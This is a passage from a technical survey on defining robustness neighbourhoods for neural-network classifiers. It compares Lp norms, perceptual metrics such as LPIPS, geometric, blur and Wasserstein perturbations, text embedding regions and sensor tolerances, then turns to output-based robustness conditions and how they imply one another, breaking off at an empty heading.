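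The L2 and L∞ results are less relevant to current practice. The L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the radius now usual for CIFAR-10, and the L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual radius. Sharif and colleagues found no established limit for L2 and chose 6 by trial. They acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people.

The best defence of Lp norms is that a sufficiently small Lp change produces an image that people can't distinguish from the original. Gilmer and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of these norms, agree on this point. Any reasonable measure of similarity would treat two pictures that look identical as similar, so a classifier that changes its answer within such a small Lp ball is at fault, unless the input is right at the true boundary between two classes, where the label has to switch somewhere. The adversarial examples that Szegedy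 and colleagues found in 2013 therefore showed a defect, whatever the right metric is.

This argument for the tiny ball applies only when a classifier fails the test. A classifier that passes may still fail on the rotated dog or the digit with a cluttered background. Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, had studied small Lp changes with colleagues in 2014 as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had concluded that the solutions did not carry over, since the best defences essentially optimised directly for the chosen norm and did not seem to help against other kinds of change.

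### When people first notice a change

Labelling is a coarse test, since people can see that a picture has changed long before they would give it another label. It also covers only the norms and radii that the experimenters try. Sen and colleagues avoided both problems by testing the hypothesis that there is some p, and for each image x some radius r(x), such that a typical viewer notices a change exactly when ‖x′ − x‖p reaches r(x). Psychologists call a threshold like r(x) the just-noticeable difference.

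Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a fixed pattern of change step by step. They submitted the image as soon as it looked different from the original. In most patterns, each step moved every affected colour value by one level on a scale from 0 to 255. Four extra trials introduced an obvious change at step 20 to check attention. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who missed that point by more than two steps in any of these trials, which left 42 of 68 participants.

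The design makes it possible to test every p at once. If a pattern moves s colour values by a levels each, then

> ‖x′ − x‖p = a · s^(1/p).

Two patterns with the same s have the same factor s^(1/p) for every p, including L∞, where the factor is 1 and the size is a. If any Lp norm matched perception, people would therefore notice both patterns at the same step a.

Two of the patterns each changed 288 red values in the photograph of the cat, one at random positions across the image and the other around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at step 62 and the change around the eyes at step 37. If the two sets of answers came from the same distribution, a difference this large would arise about once in 100,000 experiments. No choice of p can explain the difference, because an Lp norm does not depend on where in the image a change occurs.

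Other comparisons gave similar results. In the panda image, participants noticed changes to the red values of 288 pixels at step 57.5, but changes to all three colour values of 96 pixels, also 288 values in total, at step 31. They noticed a change to a central square of the panda image at step 6 and the same change to the whole image only at step 9.5, although the second change is larger in every Lp norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square made the change easier to notice.

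L0 fails for a different reason. It does not measure the strength of a change, so it implies that a given pattern is visible either at every strength or at none.

The hypothesis already allows a different radius ε for each photograph, so adjusting ε image by image does not make it true. A small enough radius would still exclude all noticeable changes, but it would also exclude many unnoticeable ones.

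Sen and colleagues also asked which measure comes closest to human perception. For each photograph, they took all the images that participants had submitted as just noticeably different and computed their distances from the original. A perfect measure would give the same distance every time, so they ranked the measures by how much the distances varied, after correcting for scale. The rarely used L3 norm varied least. It still gave clearly different distances for different patterns, and Sen and colleagues present it only as the best of several poor measures. The experiment used just three photographs, and participants could return to the original at any time, which someone checking images for tampering often can't do.

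### Distances designed to match perception

If pixel norms fit perception badly, an analyst can use a measure that fits it better. An older example is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows and gives each window separate scores for average brightness, contrast and how closely the patterns of light and dark correlate. The product of the three scores is 1 if the images are identical.

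SSIM has the same two weaknesses as the Lp norms. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the photograph of the horse and its slightly rotated copy. When they replaced one actor's face in a photograph with another's, the SSIM between the original and the altered version was 0.95. Adding noise to the original instead gave 0.87, so SSIM rated a different person's face as more similar to the original than a grainy picture of the same person. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, SSIM also did not match the point at which people first noticed a change.

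Combining distance measures does not automatically help. Counting an image as near if it passes either of two tests still lets in every dissimilar image that passes one of them, while requiring it to pass both still leaves out every similar image that fails one.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two images by their effect on a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

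1. Run both images through a trained image classifier, such as the early convolutional network AlexNet, and record the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At each position in a layer, the outputs form a vector with one entry per channel, where each channel detects a different visual pattern. Divide this vector by its L2 length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. Divide all the values in a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that layers with many positions don't dominate.
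4. Join the results for all layers into one long vector, φ(x).
5. The distance between x and x′ is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖2.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. Step 2 turns the outputs (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between the two images that produced them is zero. It turns a third image's outputs, (4, 3), into (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.28 from the other two. The distance depends on the relative strength of the patterns in the image, not their overall strength. Zhang and colleagues also weighted the channels to fit human judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because the distance matches perception well without them.

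Laidlaw and colleagues then used LPIPS to define a neighbourhood as all images x′ with ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖2 ≤ ε. This set has no simple shape in pixel space. For a small change δ, the distance is approximately ‖Jδ‖2, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. Close to x, the neighbourhood is therefore roughly an ellipsoid, as with a weighted L2 norm, but the tolerances come from a network instead of a person and differ from one image to the next.

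To check this distance against human vision, they showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated with the share of pairs that people called different (r = 0.94). Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than L2.

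Sen and colleagues had rejected distances between network features, but their result is compatible with that of Laidlaw and colleagues. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of another network, without the normalisation in steps 2 and 3, and required equal distances at the point where people first notice a change. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages over whole groups of images, and these can correlate well even if the distance is wrong for many individual images.

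Training with the new neighbourhood improved robustness across different types of attack. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues measured union accuracy over four attacks: L∞, L2, small spatial distortions and shifts in colour. Networks trained only on L∞ or only on L2 attacks scored 1.0% and 4.0%. The best network trained on all four attacks scored 21.4%, and one trained on attacks within an LPIPS ball scored 27.8%, although its training included none of the four. Under L∞ attacks alone, however, this network scored 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for the network trained only on L∞ attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 86.8%.

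### Attacks on learned distances

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues noted that some of the best measures of whether two images show the same thing depend on deep networks, even though one purpose of such measures is to test the robustness of deep networks. This circularity is greatest when the classifier under test also supplies φ. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this variant, in which the distance changes as the classifier trains, and another that uses a separate, fixed network.

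Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily an attacker can mislead such distances. They used 12,227 sets of images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions, where all the human raters had agreed which version was closer to the reference. They then imperceptibly altered the closer version until the metric ranked it as farther away. All the tested metrics were vulnerable, including LPIPS and older measures that don't use neural networks. Changes designed to mislead LPIPS could also mislead other metrics whose internal workings the attacker didn't know. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, found the same weakness in newer metrics that combine several vision transformers.

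These attacks make a similar image distant in LPIPS, so images can be similar without being close in LPIPS. An attacker could push an image out of the LPIPS ball without any visible change, and a proof of robustness for the ball would no longer apply to it. Sen and colleagues' data show the same effect. For the macaw, the median distance between network features at the point where people first noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial pattern, even though both changes were equally noticeable to people.

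Researchers have tried to build metrics that resist such attacks, including *R-LPIPS* (2023), a robust version of LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues sought a provable guarantee by using a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further in L2 than its input does. If a metric measures the distance between such a network's outputs for two images, changing one image by δ changes that distance by at most ‖δ‖2. This guarantee holds within an L2 ball in pixel space, so the perceptual metric's reliability is still measured with the norm it was supposed to replace.

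### Why a perfect distance would already solve the task

A better metric might avoid all these problems, but a result by Tramèr and colleagues limits how good a metric can be. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if inputs of the same class are always closer than inputs of different classes:

> if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Lp norms do not match how people judge similarity between natural images. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm was invisible.

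Their lemma states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input. The proof shows how to construct either one from the other.

Suppose first that an aligned distance is available. We can then build a classifier from one labelled example of each class, counting the oracle's "garbage class" as a class. For MNIST this takes eleven images. The classifier gives a new input x the label of the nearest example under this distance. Exactly one example has the same true label as x, and by alignment it is strictly closer to x than all the others, so the classifier is always correct.

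Now suppose that a perfect classifier f is available. Define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Inputs of the same class are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, so this distance is aligned. ∎

The second half also shows that an aligned distance can be useless for a local claim. Under this distance, every ball around x with a radius below 1 is the whole class of x. Robustness in that ball would mean that the classifier gives the same answer to every possible image of a 3, which is not a local property.

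The lemma does not rule out sound local claims, because they require much less than alignment. A local claim concerns one input x and one radius, and it requires only that the ball of that radius around x stays inside the true class of x. In the threshold example from the first section, where the true label switches from "low" to "high" at 0.6, even ordinary distance on the line is misaligned, because 0.5 is closer to the high number 0.65 (0.15 away) than to the low number 0.2 (0.3 away). But every number within 0.09 of 0.5 is low, so it is correct to require the answer "low" throughout that interval.

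The same holds for images. If all sufficiently small changes to an image preserve its label, then by the conversion inequalities in the last section, some small ball around it lies inside its class in each of L1, L2 and L∞. L0 is different because even the smallest possible change in L0 can turn a pixel from black to white.

Misalignment rules out a ball that contains every input that should get the same answer and no others. Any ball around 0.5 that reaches 0.2 also contains 0.65, and requiring the answer "low" there would be a mistake. A ball that stops short of 0.6 excludes 0.2, so the classifier could label 0.2 "high" and still meet the requirement. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. It is 0.1 at 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.59, so a radius of 0.05 is safe for the first input and too large for the second.

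## Neighbourhoods defined by what can happen to an input

Instead of looking for a better distance between inputs, an analyst can describe the change itself, such as a small rotation. Let T(x, θ) be the result of applying a change with parameter θ to the input x, and let Θ be the set of parameter values that the analyst allows. The neighbourhood is then

> N(x) = {T(x, θ) : θ in Θ}.

For rotations of up to 10 degrees, θ is the angle and Θ is the interval from −10 to 10. The classifier is locally robust at x if it gives T(x, θ) the same class as x for every θ in Θ.

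An L2 or L∞ ball around an MNIST digit lets 784 pixel values vary, but a rotation has only one parameter, so the rotated versions of a digit form a curve in the input space. The curve bends, so the midpoint of two rotated versions is an image of two faint, overlapping digits, which is not a rotation of the original. An L1, L2 or L∞ ball, by contrast, contains the midpoint of any two of its points.

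This kind of neighbourhood can also be asymmetric. If x′ is in the ball of radius ε around x, then x is in the ball of radius ε around x′. But suppose the allowed change is dimming, which multiplies every pixel by a number between 0.8 and 1. The neighbourhood of x contains 0.8x, but the neighbourhood of 0.8x does not contain x, because recovering x requires a factor of 1.25.

### Brightness and contrast

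A simple model of a change in lighting multiplies every pixel by a contrast factor a and adds a brightness shift b:

> x′ = a·x + b,

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off. Let a range from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from −0.1 to 0.1. A black pixel can then take values from 0 to 0.1, a mid-grey pixel from 0.3 to 0.7 and a white pixel from 0.7 to 1. If the image has a white pixel, an L∞ ball needs a radius of 0.3 to contain all these images, about ten times the usual radius for CIFAR-10. It would also contain a vast number of images in which the pixels change independently.

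A classifier can be robust to large changes in lighting and still have a small robustness radius in L∞. Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.3), and a classifier with the score x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, which is 0.3 for this image. The L∞ distance to the boundary is 0.3/2 = 0.15. A change in lighting that multiplies both pixels by a and adds b gives a score of 0.5a − 0.2, because b cancels out. The score stays at 0.2 or more throughout the allowed range, even if pixel values are capped at 1, although the first pixel can change by as much as 0.26.

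This neighbourhood leaves out uneven lighting. A shadow that falls only on the first pixel and lowers it to 0.45 makes the score negative.

When a change to an input has only one parameter, an analyst may be able to test every value. Huang and colleagues describe VeriVis, a 2017 framework that does this for 12 kinds of change, including brightness, contrast, occlusion and smoothing. Each kind has a key parameter with few enough values to run the network on every resulting image. Such exhaustive testing is impossible when each of a digit's 784 pixels can change by up to one grey level in either direction, because there are 3^784 possible images.

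### Rotation, translation and scaling

A rotated image needs a value at each point of the pixel grid, but the rotation moves the original pixels off the grid. So for each pixel of the new image, software calculates which position in the original the rotation would bring there, and estimates the brightness at that position from nearby pixels. The most common rule, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. For the position (3.25, 7.5), the weights are 0.375 each for pixels (3, 7) and (3, 8), and 0.125 each for (4, 7) and (4, 8).

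The interpolation rule is part of the definition of the neighbourhood, because different rules produce different images from the same angles. Bilinear interpolation blurs the image slightly, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then back does not restore it. The formula in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) also treats everything outside the original image as black. This makes no difference to a digit on a black background, but it gives a rotated photograph black corners, which a tilted camera would not produce.

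Interpolation also makes each pixel a complicated function of the angle, and computing the exact set of rotated images is intractable. Cohen and colleagues instead enclose it in a larger set that a verifier can handle. Their method, Super-DeepG, splits the range of angles into short intervals. Within each interval it finds two straight lines for every pixel, one that stays below the pixel's value and one that stays above it:

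> A₁θ + B₁ ≤ pixel value at angle θ ≤ A₂θ + B₂.

The method finds the lower line by fitting a line under the pixel's values at a few sample angles, then lowering that line by a margin based on how fast the value can change between samples. If the classifier gives the right answer for every image between the lines, it does so for every rotated image.

The table shows results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. An image counts as certified if the proof covers every change in the range.

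| Dataset and change | Correct when unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST, shift of up to one pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% |

On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the method certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The network had no special training for geometric changes.

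The certified share also depends on how tightly the lines enclose the rotated images, so an image without a certificate may still be safe. The MNIST result of 98% used intervals of 1 degree. With intervals of 6 degrees, the share fell to 86% for the same network and rotated images. On the CIFAR-10 network, Super-DeepG certified 65%, while an earlier verifier, FGV, certified at most 23%.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) introduced FGV in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. They made it fast enough to use during training and also applied it to a network for autonomous driving. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but their experiments cover only standard image classifiers. Their settings allow comparison with earlier methods, and the angles do not model how an aircraft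 moves on its approach.

Each row of the table concerns one kind of change, but a classifier that is robust to rotation and to translation separately may not be robust to both at once. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) combines rotation, translation and scaling in a neighbourhood with four parameters: the angle, the scale, and the horizontal and vertical shifts. The paper uses such neighbourhoods to compare large ImageNet classifiers.

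None of these sets includes local bending. Huang and colleagues show an MNIST 9 that a network labels 8 after an attack bends it very slightly. The attack moves each pixel horizontally and vertically by separate amounts, so the neighbourhood has 2 × 784 = 1,568 parameters, compared with 784 for an L∞ ball around the same digit.

### Blur and changes of colour

A blur changes neighbouring pixels together, but most verifiers take a separate interval for each input value. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) solves this with VeriS, a method that encodes the change as a small network in front of the classifier.

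A simple blur shows how this can work. Let Bx be the fully blurred version of an image x, and let t be the strength of the blur, from 0 to 1:

> x′ = x + t·(Bx − x).

Since x and Bx are fixed, every pixel of x′ is a linear function of t. A layer with input t, weights Bx − x and biases x computes the blurred image and passes it to the classifier. The combined network has one input, and a standard verifier can check whether its predicted class stays the same for all t in an interval.

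Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the full blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. At t = 0.6 the row becomes 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0. If each pixel had its own interval, the verifier would also have to check rows in which the centre drops to 0.6 while its neighbours stay at 0. The blur never produces such rows, but one of them might be an adversarial example.

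Duong and colleagues tested VeriS on 5,508 verification problems from image classification, audio processing and healthcare. Together with existing verifiers, it verified 78% of the specifications. This figure combines very different tasks, so it does not estimate robustness to any particular blur. The method covers linear changes, whether they apply the same rule everywhere in the input or a rule that varies with position. It leaves out median smoothing, one of the changes in VeriVis, because a median is not a linear function of the pixels.

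Other realistic changes have no simple formula. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) kept the lightness of each pixel in a photograph and used a neural network trained to colour black-and-white pictures to generate new colours. They guided the network with 50 colour samples from parts of the original whose colour is predictable, such as a grey road, and constrained it less on objects that can be any colour, such as umbrellas. On ImageNet, the attack made a standard classifier give the wrong answer they had chosen in 99.78% of cases.

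The neighbourhood here is the set of images the colouring network can produce. It has no stated limit on the size of the change, and nothing guarantees that every image in it looks natural or keeps its true class. Bhattad and colleagues used human studies to check this for the images they generated, which is reasonable evidence for an attack but would not be enough for a certificate.

### Wasserstein distance: the cost of moving brightness

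The Wasserstein distance measures how far brightness has to move to turn one image into another. It treats the brightness of a pixel as an amount of material. A transport plan specifies the amount Πᵢⱼ that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit between them, usually the distance between the two pixels. As *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it for two images with the same total brightness, the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

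> W(x, x′) = min Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where the amounts leaving each pixel add up to its brightness in x and the amounts arriving add up to its brightness in x′. If a single white pixel on a black background moves one place, the distance is 1, and if it moves four places, the distance is 4. The L2 distance is √2 in both cases.

A Wasserstein ball is still a metric ball, but unlike an Lp ball, its shape depends on where pixels are in the image. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong et al., 2019) used this neighbourhood to attack image classifiers. At a radius of 0.1, which allows 10% of an image's total brightness to move by one pixel, the attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 3%. After adversarial training, accuracy under the attack was 76%.

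At the radius Wong and Schmidt used, the distance covers very little translation, although they expected it to cover natural changes such as translation and rotation. Moving a whole greyscale digit by one pixel moves all of its brightness by one pixel, so the distance is 1, ten times the radius.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found that the original definition did not count dimming an image as a change, because it scaled every image to a total brightness of 1 before measuring distance. When they divided all pixel values by 30, the network that Wong and Schmidt had trained for MNIST misclassified 86% of the test images, even though each dimmed image was at distance zero from its original. The corrected neighbourhood contains only images with valid pixel values and the same total brightness as x, so it excludes the changes in lighting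 described above.

The perturbed image must also have valid pixel values. The original attack clipped them to the range from 0 to 1 at the end of each step, which can push an image out of the Wasserstein ball. With stronger attacks, clipping took images 50% over the allowed radius on average. Hu and colleagues enforced the pixel range and the radius together and also improved the search. At one radius, Wong and Schmidt's trained CIFAR-10 network kept 82% accuracy under the old attack but only 20% under the new one, so its earlier robustness was largely a result of weak testing. A proof would avoid this problem, and *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) proposed what it described as the first certified defence for this kind of neighbourhood.

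### A different width for each feature

The weighted L∞ ball from the section on norms is a box with a separate tolerance for each feature, chosen there from knowledge of the application. *VeNuS* (2022) describes a system that derives the tolerances from the network instead. It uses a verifier to find the directions in which the box can grow while the network remains robust, and keeps enlarging the box to maximise a measure of its size, such as volume.

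The resulting neighbourhoods contained 10^407 times as many distinct images as uniform balls, but their average diameter was only 1.28 times as large. The diameter is the more informative figure, because small gains in each feature multiply into a huge difference in the number of images. For example, widening the range of each of 784 pixels by 28% multiplies the number of possible images by about 10^84.

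These boxes show which pixels a network is sensitive to. They can't serve as a requirement, because the method searches for a region where the network already succeeds. If the network is too sensitive to one important pixel, the box is narrow in that direction.

### Text

Changing an image's pixel values slightly produces another image, as long as the values stay in range, but a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. One way to define a neighbourhood for a sentence is to list acceptable synonyms for each word and allow every combination. If each word in a ten-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5^10, or almost ten million, versions. This set leaves out changes of word order and typing errors, and may include substitutions that are wrong in context.

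Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It covers typing errors, but a single edit can change a text's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", and a paraphrase can be dozens of edits away.

Language classifiers first convert a sentence into a vector, called its embedding. A third approach is to draw an ordinary ball around the embedding and give it to a verifier designed for images. However, most vectors in the ball may not be the embedding of any sentence. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap and measure how much it matters.

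They used two small classifiers with embeddings of 30 numbers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. They drew an L∞ ball, which they call a cube, around each of the 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical questions. They then generated new versions of the questions by changing letters, words or, for the medical questions, whole sentences, and counted how many fell inside any of the cubes.

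They also tried boxes that follow the meaning of a question more closely. They embedded a question and several edited versions of it, rotated the space so that a box would fit the vectors more tightly, and took the smallest box containing them all. The robot boxes in the table use edits to words, and the medical boxes use rewritten sentences.

| Region | Robot: new sentences inside | Robot: regions proved robust | Medical: new sentences inside | Medical: regions proved robust |
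|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Box around edited versions | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The small medical cubes have the highest success rate in the table, 97.86%, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences, so the rate doesn't show that the classifier handles rephrased questions reliably. Increasing ε tenfold multiplies the volume of a 30-dimensional cube by 10^30, and nearly all the proofs then fail.

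The boxes do better than cubes of similar volume, so the shape of the region matters as well as its size. With a more precise verifier, the share of proved regions rose to 11.69% for the robot boxes and 61.57% for the medical boxes, compared with 1.79% and 37.96% for the larger cubes. But the percentages of sentences that fall inside the regions also count regions without a proof. The new sentences also came partly from the same kinds of edit that define the boxes, which favours the boxes.

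A region can also contain sentences that should get a different answer. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a robot. If its embedding lay in a verified region, the proof would guarantee that the classifier gets it wrong. Whether an edit preserves the correct answer also depends on the task. "Are you a robot?" and "Aren't you a robot?" mean the same thing, so Casadio and colleagues could include negation among their edits, but in film reviews negation would often reverse the correct label.

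### Sensor readings

Ranges are easier to justify when each input is a physical quantity. The ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues verified in 2017, advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Their inputs include the speeds of the two aircraft and the distance between them. Suppose the distance reading is accurate to within 50 metres and the speed readings to within 2 metres per second. The true values then lie in a box with those tolerances around the measured values, and the sensors' specifications justify its size. The box does not cover errors from delayed readings or broken sensors, which can be much larger.

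For a satellite, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, chose the changes together with domain experts. Their classifier looks for early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. It receives a series of measurements of a wheel's speed and friction, and reports either normal operation or one of four anomalies at one of three levels of urgency. The experts' list consisted of:

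- random noise, in Gaussian, uniform and Poisson versions
- a slowly growing error, as from a sensor that is wearing out
- missing data, as from a communication problem
- a change in the scale of the whole signal

Longuet and colleagues set the strengths using the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original signal with the power of the change on a logarithmic scale. They went down to 20 decibels for changes of scale, which corresponds to a 10% change, and to 35 decibels for the other changes except missing data. At 35 decibels, the typical size of the disturbance is about 1.8% of the signal's. They chose these limits partly on the experts' advice and partly because the classifier always lost its robustness beyond them, so the experiment locates the point at which the classifier fails. An operator would still need to know how much noise the satellite's sensors produce to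 decide whether the classifier is good enough.

Ordinary software condenses the measurements into histograms before they reach the neural networks, and no available tool could analyse that software formally. Longuet and colleagues therefore disturbed each series ten times, computed the ten histograms and took the lowest and highest value of each bar. A verifier then checked every histogram between these limits. This leaves another gap in the analysis, because the limits can include histograms that no disturbance would produce and exclude some that a disturbance would produce.

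They found that the envelope changed little after ten copies. But with random noise, if ties are rare, an eleventh copy has a 2 in 11 (18%) chance of falling outside the range of the first ten in any given bar. Because the noise can produce copies outside the envelope, the result is proven for the envelope but is only evidence about the noise.

Within these limits, the effect depended heavily on the kind of disturbance, so a single radius for "noise" would have hidden large differences. Changing the scale by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, but removing up to half of the data had little effect for most classes. The networks tolerated uniform noise much better than Poisson noise of similar power.

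### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks an analyst to specify

The international standard 24029-2 on formal methods for assessing neural networks, from ISO/IEC (2023), uses the word "stability" for an output that remains the same when the input changes. An analyst who claims stability must define at least:

- the set of input values over which the claim holds
- the set of output values
- the stability property that the network should have

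The analyst must specify the set of inputs using clearly defined attributes, and should put limits on those attributes. They can be numeric, such as the brightness of a pixel, or non-numeric, such as the words in a sentence. To compare two networks, the analyst must use the same task, set of inputs and objective for both.

These rules make a claim precise, but the analyst still chooses the attributes and limits. In the standard's example of a local property, a network should still recognise a car in every image made by rotating the original by up to 5 degrees. The example does not specify how to interpolate between pixels or how to fill the empty corners, so two laboratories could follow it and test different sets of images.

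## Which outputs count as the same response

A robustness claim depends on both the neighbourhood and how much the classifier's response may vary within it. Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.99 of being a 7, and gives a slightly altered copy a probability of 0.60. These responses are equivalent for a system that uses only the predicted digit, but a system that sends every digit with a probability below 0.9 to a human reader would accept the first image and send the second for review.

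### Four conditions on the output

Let f(x) be the logits, p(x) the softmax probabilities, and g(x) whichever of the two the analyst compares. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared four conditions that researchers had used, openly or implicitly, when training robust networks. Each condition must hold for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

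| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | argmax f(x′) = c |
| Strong classification robustness | p_c(x′) > η |
| Standard robustness | ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

The reference class c can be the network's prediction at x or the true label. The threshold η is the lowest acceptable probability for c, δ is the largest acceptable change in the output, and L is the largest acceptable ratio of output change to input change.

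Strong classification robustness exists because some training methods penalise a network for violating a condition, and the penalty must shrink gradually as the network improves. The predicted class jumps from one value to another, so it gives the optimiser no direction for improvement. The probability of class c changes smoothly, and DL2, a training method from 2019, therefore required this probability to exceed 0.52.

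### Which conditions imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL. For any x′ in the ball, the output moves by at most L · ‖x′ − x‖, and since ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, this is at most εL. ∎

The converse fails because standard robustness doesn't relate the size of the output change to the size of the input change. For example, on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the output of the function min(100|x|, 1) never moves more than 1 from its value at 0, so the function satisfies standard robustness there with δ = 1. But the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, so Lipschitz robustness requires L to be at least 100, although δ/ε is only 10. For the function √|x|, no constant is large enough, because the slope grows without limit near 0. A network built from ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0), consists of linear pieces and always has a finite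 L, but L can be far larger than δ/ε.

Lipschitz robustness at x is also weaker than standard Lipschitz continuity, because it compares each x′ only with the centre, x. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. This function is discontinuous everywhere except at 0, but it is Lipschitz robust at 0 with L = 1 for every radius, because its output is never further from 0 than its input. The Lipschitz property in the survey by Huang and colleagues compares all pairs of inputs in the region, so this function does not satisfy it.

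Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5. The probabilities add up to 1, so if class c has more than 0.5, the other classes together have less than 0.5 and none of them can win. With the strict inequality in the table, η = 0.5 is also enough. With η = 0.4 the implication can fail, since the probabilities 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13 put class c above the threshold but in second place. Classification robustness does not imply strong classification robustness either, because among ten classes c can win comfortably with a probability of only 0.30.

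### Output distance and class stability

Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. The table shows four changes in the probabilities of two classes, with δ = 0.1 and the L∞ norm as the output distance.

| Before | After | Output distance | Within δ | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.15 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 0.85, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.40 | no | no |
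| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.39 | no | yes |

Casadio and colleagues argue that output distance is the better criterion when the network is uncertain. On this view, a network that gives 7 and 9 nearly equal probabilities should be allowed to switch its prediction after a tiny alteration, but a jump in the probability of 7 from 0.51 to 0.91 is a fault even though the predicted class stays the same. This is convincing if somebody uses the probabilities. If a sorting machine acts only on the predicted class, however, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 sends a letter to the wrong town, while the jump to 0.91 has no effect.

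The margin m, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, links the two conditions. If standard robustness holds with δ < m/2 in the L∞ norm, the highest score falls by less than m/2 and every other score rises by less than m/2, so the class can't change. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, this guarantee requires δ below 0.01, while with 0.99 and 0.01 any δ below 0.49 is enough. In the L2 norm, δ < m/√2 is enough.

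Together with the Lipschitz condition, this gives a certificate for the class. The output moves by at most Lε, so the class cannot change within any radius below m/(2L) over which the condition holds. With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the limit is 0.15. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers ten years of networks designed to support such certificates, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes tighter values of L for the region around a given input. The certificate is valid only if L is a proven upper bound. For example, the training method in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises violations of the Lipschitz condition between each training image and a randomly chosen neighbour, which encourages a small L but doesn't guarantee one.

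A value of δ or L also has little meaning unless the scale of the outputs is known. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but multiplies the output distances by 10. The size of a change can differ greatly between logits and probabilities. If the logits of two classes go from 10 and 0 to 20 and 0, the logit distance is 10, but the leading probability rises by less than 0.0001.

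### One network, three verdicts

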